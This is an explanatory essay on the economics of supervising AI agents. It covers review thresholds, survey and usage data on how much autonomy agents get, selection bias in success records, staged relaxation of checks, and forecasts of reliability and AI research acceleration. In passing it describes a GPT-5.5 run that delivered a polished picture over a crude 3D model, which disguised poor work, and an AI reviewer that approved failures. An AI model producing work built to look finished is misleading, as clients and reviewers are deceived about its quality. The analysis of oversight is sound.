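A firm rarely has a list of every comparable attempt, but it still has to decide how closely to check its agents. The success rate it needs depends on what is at stake. Let V be the value of a successful task and L the cost of a failure that nobody catches. A review costs h and catches a share d of failures, and the firm discards the bad work it catches. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

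unattended: p × V − (1 − p) × L

reviewed: p × V − h − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L.

Suppose an agent fills in customs declarations. A correct one is worth $100, and a wrong one that gets through costs $5,000. A review costs $20 and catches 90% of the wrong ones:

| Success rate | Gain per task, reviewed | Gain per task, unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −$10 | −$665 |
| 90% | $20 | −$410 |
| 98% | $68 | −$2 |
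| 99% | $74 | $49 |
| 99.9% | $79 | $95 |

Reviewed work pays above a success rate of about 87%, and unattended work above about 98%. But dropping the review pays only above about 99.6%. The condition is the same as for unattended refunds, except that it counts only the failures a review would catch:

(1 − p) × d × L < h.

At success rates between 98% and 99.6%, the agent makes money unattended but would make more with a reviewer. A firm that asks only whether unattended work is profitable will stop checking too early. At 99%, stopping too early costs the firm $25 per task.

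To be 95% confident that an agent is above the last threshold, the firm would also need to see about 670 typical declarations in a row without a mistake.

### What moves the thresholds

Each row here changes one number in the customs example:

| Change | Reviewed work pays above | Unattended work pays above | Dropping review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 98% | 99.6% |
| A failure costs $200 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
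| A failure costs $50,000 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| A review costs $2 | 84% | 98% | 99.96% |
| A review catches 99% of failures | 47% | 98% | 99.6% |
| A review catches 50% of failures | 97% | 98% | 99.2% |

Being able to undo a mistake makes the largest difference. If the customs office lets the firm correct a declaration for a $200 fee, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is good enough to work unattended. If each failure costs $5,000, the same agent barely pays for itself with a reviewer checking its work.

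Cheap checking makes agents useful earlier, but it is also worth continuing for longer. If a review costs $2, the firm should keep reviewing until the agent fails less than once in about 2,000 tasks. A program that checks every result for a fraction of a cent may be worth keeping permanently.

When an agent is weak, thorough checking matters more than cheap checking. A firm can profit from an agent that fails half the time if a reviewer catches 99% of the failures, but if the reviewer catches only half of them, the agent has to be almost good enough to work alone.

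If the firm can't tell risky tasks from safe ones, reviewing a random half of all tasks gives an average gain midway between reviewing all and reviewing none, so it is never the best policy based on average gain alone. Reviewing a random sample is still useful because it shows whether the success rate has changed.

### How far agents go before someone steps in

Few companies publish how they control their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They then analysed the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most about ten, and 47% said fewer than five.

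Sixteen of the 20 teams had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so only in an isolated test environment with rigorous automatic checks.

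Many of these teams limited the harm a failure could do instead of waiting for a higher success rate. One agent investigates faults in live software but can only write reports for engineers. Other teams let agents change code or settings but test each change before it reaches the live system. About half of the surveyed agents (52%) serve their company's employees, who can notice errors before customers do.

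Average success rates played a small part in these decisions. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions. Building a benchmark took some teams months, and in some jobs the right answer isn't known until later. The team behind the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval. A team that can't measure *p* can still limit *L*, for example by allowing the agent only a few steps.

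These developers worried more about reliability than about regulation. In the survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so fewer than 38% were mainly concerned about reliability.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the short limits to models not yet being reliable enough for long autonomous work. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could remain a deliberate design choice even after models become reliable enough. The step counts fit both views. Even a very reliable agent should stop for approval if its next action could cost $50,000 and a person can check it in a minute. Some teams also limited steps to keep runs from taking too long.

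The survey ended in October 2025, and most of the interviewed teams that named their models used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the analysis left out systems that never reached a pilot. The study is therefore good evidence of how successful teams control their agents, but weak evidence of how many steps a current agent could safely take.

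### From approving each action to watching

Users of coding agents give them much more freedom. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action.

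This change makes sense for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version and run tests before anyone else uses the new one. It also saves people a lot of time. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. A user who approved every action would have little time for anything else.

The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes these users catch. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Automatic approval may also rise partly because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, which could raise the average even if nobody changed their mind.

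Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Asking which design the user prefers does little to prevent a harmful mistake later, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

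Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A firm that required approval only for irreversible actions could prevent much of the possible damage, and if those actions were spread evenly, it would need to review only about one in every 125.

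People were involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks. If complex tasks fail more often, the decision rule would seem to call for checking them more. But reviewing each action in a long task takes more effort, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users may bring more of the complex work. These figures rely on Claude's classification of each action, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks customers made afterwards.

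### Whether people trust agents too little

Anthropic argues that its data show a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were learning to use autonomy that models could already handle. Anthropic also contrasts these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours.

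That contrast is weak evidence of an overhang. Anthropic notes that turn length measures the agent's running time, not human working time. The success rates differ even more. With a constant hazard, a five-hour horizon at 50% success implies a 99% horizon of only about four minutes of human work. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore has good reason to check an agent long before it has done five hours' worth of work.

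Turn length also depends on who is using the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout.

Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, though, in which case the staff may have given the agent about the right amount of freedom in both months.

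### Success on work that people chose to delegate

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete real research tasks that its employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share that agents completed without human help:

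| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An equal mix of the two would average 52%, which is far below the success rate for monitoring and about twice the rate for writing that code.

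The success rate a team needs also differs between these jobs. An agent monitoring a training run wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time if it raises a false alarm, but it may waste days of computing if it misses a real fault. Code that fails its tests does little harm, while a hidden fault in code that passes them could affect every user. So even the 79% doesn't show that agents are ready to monitor training runs unattended.

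Success also fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. The tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so under a constant hazard a 46% success rate would fall to 21%, but agents completed 35%. In March, they completed 13%, compared with a predicted 5%. The hazard may fall as tasks get longer, as it seems to across METR's test suite. But the result may also reflect which tasks employees choose to delegate. They have more to lose by giving an agent a full day's task, and may do so only when they think the task suits the agent.

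An agent may need help even on a task it completes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports earlier OpenAI figures, from September, which show that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that the success charts in the September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates were too high.

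Agents that succeed less than 50% of the time can still be worth paying for when researchers can discard the failures. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents.

### How selection distorts the record

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of a department's routine tasks and 25% of its unusual ones, and the department has equal numbers of each. It would succeed at 60% of the department's tasks overall. But if employees give it nine routine tasks for every unusual one, they will see it succeed 88% of the time.

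That 88% accurately describes the work the agent did but poorly predicts how it would do on the rest. If these tasks had the costs in the customs example, 88% would be just enough for reviewed work to pay. A manager who then handed over everything would lose $160 per task, even with a reviewer.

Employees' choice of which tasks to hand over can also hide an agent's improvement. Suppose a new version succeeds at 75% of unusual tasks, and employees then give it equal numbers of routine and unusual tasks. Its success rate in use would be 85%, three percentage points lower than the old version's, even though it is better at unusual tasks and no worse at routine ones.

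Records of use therefore reflect trust as well as ability, and people may trust an agent more or less than its ability warrants. Someone who saw an agent fail a year ago may still do the work by hand, and so not learn whether the agent can do it now. Someone else may approve every action only because that is the software's default, which gives them no evidence that they could check less.

Too much trust can last just as long if the failures are hard to see. An agent with a 99% success rate has about a 60% chance of completing 50 tasks without a mistake. After a run like that, a reviewer may stop reading carefully, even though reviewing is still worth $25 per task at that success rate in the customs example. If a missed mistake then causes damage, the reviewer will trust the agent less only if someone traces the damage to it.

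### Paid projects that nobody selected for the agent

A fixed set of real jobs avoids part of this problem because agents must attempt all of them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

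The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for newer models: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Progress on this scale can make an agent's work worth using if someone reviews it, even though the work is still too unreliable to use unchecked. If successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would have produced about $90 worth of acceptable work per project attempted, while the testers let it spend up to $150 on each. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the value of acceptable work rises to about $240 per project, which could cover the agent's costs and a client's time to inspect the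 result. But a client who used every result without checking it would get substandard work on 59% of projects.

The client would also have trouble using a project's length to predict whether it would go well. On this index, success rose slightly with the time a human would need. Agents could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from the index.

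Checking this work is expensive because it takes professional skill. One project called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture and delivered it with a crude, misshapen model. A client would have had to open the model to notice the problem.

The researchers built an AI reviewer that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. They adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older models, but it was too lenient with newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. The judges had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved. For Opus 4.8, the share was at least 56%.

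The AI reviewer may still have caught as many as 88% of GPT-5.5's failures, close to the customs reviewer's 90%. But when only one project in 16 is good, even a reviewer that catches 88% of failures accepts more failures than successes. The quality of accepted work therefore depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the reviewer. The AI reviewer was more useful for comparing models, which it ranked in nearly the same order as people did.

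Giving credit for unfinished work can also raise a score. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the marking criteria. But when Hong (2026) tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

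A 65% result is more useful if someone can easily finish it. If an article lacks a chart and a summary, an editor can add them. If a third of its facts are wrong and the editor can't tell which, they have to check every fact and may save no time.

Even these projects are easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would not mean an agent could do a freelancer's whole job, which also includes finding out what the client wants.

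### Widening autonomy in stages

A firm can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence grows. Suppose a clinic runs a trial in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice.

The trial moves from final review to largely unattended work. The last column here shows how high the rate of faulty prescriptions could still be, with 95% confidence, if the physician had found no faults by the end of the stage:

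| Patients | What the physician does | Faults still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription | Up to 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Up to 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These limits assume that the physician notices every fault and that later patients resemble the early ones. Having 500 cases in a row without a fault would not meet the 99.6% threshold in the customs example, but it could be more than enough for a skin cream if a mistake usually means that the patient's acne doesn't improve.

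Reviewing decisions afterwards works here because people use acne treatments for weeks. A physician who spots a poor choice after a few days can still change it before it does much harm. Later review would be much less useful for an agent that sends payments.

Rare dangers are the hardest to find this way. If a prescription is unsafe for one patient in 1,000, the first 500 patients have only a 39% chance of including at least one such patient. The short list of permitted treatments protects against rare dangers better than the record does, because it limits the harm from faults nobody has seen yet.

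Once the physician checks only a sample, they can easily detect a large change in the fault rate but not a small one. Suppose the sample contains 20 prescriptions a week. If the fault rate jumped to 5%, the physician would have a 64% chance of seeing a fault in the first week and an 87% chance within two. If it rose from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of faults in a year's samples would rise only from about five to ten.

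An update to the underlying model could cause such a change. Pan and colleagues found that new models sometimes broke agents that companies had built around older ones, and one team kept the old models running for that reason. After an update, the 500 earlier prescriptions are a record of a system no longer in use, so a cautious operator would go back to approving each new prescription until the new version had its own record.

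## Forecasts: which level of reliability they assume

A clinic that relaxes its checks in stages learns how reliable its current agent is. Firms and governments also have to plan for agents that don't exist yet, so they use forecasts. Many forecasts extend a trend in average success, so their predicted dates depend on which success rate the forecaster chose to follow.

### From a trend to a date

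A forecaster who uses time horizons chooses a success rate, a growth rate, and the length of task that would count as a milestone. The wait until the milestone is then

wait = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon),

where log2 gives the number of doublings needed.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a firm wants to hand over jobs that take a person a month, or 160 hours. The horizon would have to double twice. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the agent would reach a 160-hour horizon around September 2027, but it would still fail half of the month-long jobs.

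If the firm needs 99% success, it has to wait for the 99% horizon to reach a month. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and log2(69) is 6.1 doublings. A Weibull curve with shape *k* needs 1/*k* times as many, or 8.7 if *k* is 0.7. As long as the curve keeps its shape, the delay is the same for tasks of any length:

| Success rate required | Delay after the 50% date, constant hazard | Delay after the 50% date, Weibull (*k* = 0.7) |
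|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 17 months |
| 99% | 26 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 41 months | 58 months |

The firm's date moves from September 2027 to late 2029 or late 2030. Two forecasters could agree on every measurement and still differ by three years, because only one of them assumes that somebody checks the work.

Errors in measuring the horizons affect a forecast less than the level of reliability it assumes. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift a forecast by about five months.

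The delay shrinks as progress speeds up. METR's doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 89 days when it counted only models released since 2024. The delay for 99% reliability is 39 or 56 months with the 196-day doubling time and 18 or 25 months with the 89-day one. At twice the 131-day pace, it is 13 or 19 months. If progress keeps accelerating, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the delays of 26 and 37 months at the 131-day pace fall to 20 and 26 months.

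### When the conversion fails

These delays assume that reliability improves in step with the 50% horizon, but it may improve more slowly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon, a gap of two doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was more than three doublings. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% reading for Opus 4.6 had jumped above its trend while the 80% reading had stayed on trend. One of them attributed the jump to measurement noise and said that some METR staff agreed. If the gap is really widening, forecasts of dependable work based on the 50% trend will be too early.

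Reliability can also improve faster than average task success, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra in the business workflows that Li and colleagues tested.

A small rate of random errors on tasks of every length could delay 99% reliability indefinitely. Under a constant hazard, an agent that fails 0.5% of tasks through such errors needs about one extra doubling of its 50% horizon to reach 99%. At 0.9% it needs more than three extra doublings, and at 1% it never reaches 99%, however long its 50% horizon becomes. The 80% horizon would hardly change in any of these cases, so a forecaster who watched only the 50% and 80% trends would miss the problem.

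### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

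The main public measure behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who saw only the public models, and not the unreleased ones, could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

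An index of benchmark scores mostly reflects average success. It can rise because a model now succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks it used to fail, even if it isn't dependable at any of them. If horizons are growing twice as fast and the curve has kept its shape, the delay for 99% reliability has halved, but METR's published figures don't show whether the shape has held. The speed-up may also be narrower than the term "AI progress" suggests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

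METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Anthropic therefore seems to have doubled its pace using agents that people still direct and check.

### Forecasts about work inside AI companies

The best-known forecasts of AI autonomy concern the work of AI companies themselves. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model originally estimated this date from METR's time horizons, using a threshold of 80% success.

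The required task length was largely a matter of judgement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the length he required from three years to one. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 131 days, this change brings the forecast date forward by about seven months, roughly the same as lowering the reliability threshold from 80% to 50% under a constant hazard. His median forecast moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so he must have had other reasons too.

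An agent with an 80% horizon of one working year would have a 99% horizon of about 90 hours under a constant hazard, or 24 hours under the Weibull curve. It could write most of a company's software if tests and researchers caught its mistakes, and still be unfit to work for a month on a project that nobody checks. The Automated Coder milestone doesn't rule out such checks, because the company would still employ researchers.

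By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to distrust the horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they find it unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Uplift needs no success threshold, because the time engineers spend finding and fixing an agent's mistakes already lowers it. But because it includes that time, uplift describes supervised work and can't show what would happen if the engineers stopped checking the agent's work.

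METR's report then led the group to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

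A Superhuman AI Researcher works without human colleagues, so this forecast assumes that agents check their own work. But the agents only have to achieve more than people, who also make mistakes, and a failed experiment usually just uses up some computing time. They may meet that standard even if nine in ten experiments fail, as long as they can recognise the one that succeeds.

The forecasters also do not think anyone should trust such a system. They call for a pause and warn that companies are not on track to align it (make it pursue the goals the companies intend). An agent could beat human researchers on average and still do serious harm if its goals were wrong.

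Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts do not independently confirm one another, because they draw on the same partly redacted report.

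### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

Recent models can finish tasks about a working week long, according to press coverage of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. That is close to the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the update changed the set of tasks.

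Both forecasts were about a 50% success rate, but the results that prompted the second look different at a stricter standard. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A user who planned to check the results could have counted on help with most of these tasks, but would have had a case for leaving the agent unsupervised only on the four it solved reliably, and only if they knew which tasks those were.

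Forecasters have also underestimated how useful an unreliable agent can be inside a laboratory. *METR Time Horizons* projected horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, and guessed that this would probably let companies double the speed of their internal research. METR found roughly that speedup in autumn 2026, when the horizon of public models was about a week, or one twenty-fifth of the projected six months. Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger, which explains some of the gap but probably not all.

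*AI 2027* has a similar record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. Yet by November, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Agents speed up this kind of research well before they are reliable.

### The case for following the average

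One argument for forecasting from the average is that it tracks the pace of progress. In response to the worry that real tasks need more than 50% reliability, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the trend is also exponential at 80%. If that holds at higher levels, the average gives the right growth rate, and a forecaster can add a delay to account for the reliability the work requires.

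A second argument is that agents could check one another. Planned Obsolescence observes that large projects usually divide into smaller ones. Once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might split a project of any size among worker agents and keep good enough records that no agent needs to understand the whole project.

The word "consistently" matters here. Take a six-month project of twelve 80-hour pieces, all of which have to be right. A checker inspects each piece, and a worker redoes any piece it rejects until one passes. If each attempt is independent and the checker never rejects good work, these are the chances that the whole project is right:

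| Success rate on one piece | No check | Check catches 90% of failures | Check catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 32% | 89% |
| 80% | 7% | 74% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

A worker that succeeds half the time, with a check that catches 99% of its failures, does as well as an unchecked worker that succeeds 99% of the time. A good enough check can therefore replace the 26 to 37 months of progress between 50% and 99% reliability. Where such a check exists, the 50% horizon is close to the right measure for a forecast, because failures only add to the cost. Lean provided this check in the mathematics projects.

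Agents are rarely such good checkers. In nearly half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a verification step had approved something wrong. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Dividing the work is difficult too. Cotra doubts that the arrangement would fully work, since splitting a six-month project that cleanly might be a two-month task. An error in the plan would affect every piece, and a checker comparing each piece with the plan would miss it.

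### Forecasts for unattended work elsewhere

Someone who doubts agents' reliability can accept the capability trend and still expect a long wait before agents work unattended in most firms. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. If that continued, the delays in the first table would be too short, because they assume that the balance between reliability and accuracy stays the same as agents improve.

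How well agents perform also depends on the type of work. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability study, told reporters he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

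Work that is hard to check therefore faces two delays. Agents may start from a shorter horizon because they have had less effective training, and firms need higher reliability because nobody will catch the mistakes. Naam estimated that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own research work. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or 22 months at METR's January pace. With the delay for 99% reliability added, agents would be able to do such work unattended four to five years after they pass half of the benchmark tasks of the same length. At twice the pace, the total delay would still be two years or more.

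A firm can let agents work unattended sooner by making their mistakes cheaper. In the customs example, where a wrong declaration costs $5,000, dropping the review saves money only above a success rate of about 99.6%. Under a constant hazard, an agent would reach that rate 31 months after it reached 50% on the same work. Under the Weibull curve, it would take 45 months. If the customs office allowed corrections for a $200 fee, the required rate would fall to 89%, and the wait to 11 or 16 months. This change would allow unattended work about 20 to 29 months earlier, roughly the time the agent's horizon takes to double five to seven times.
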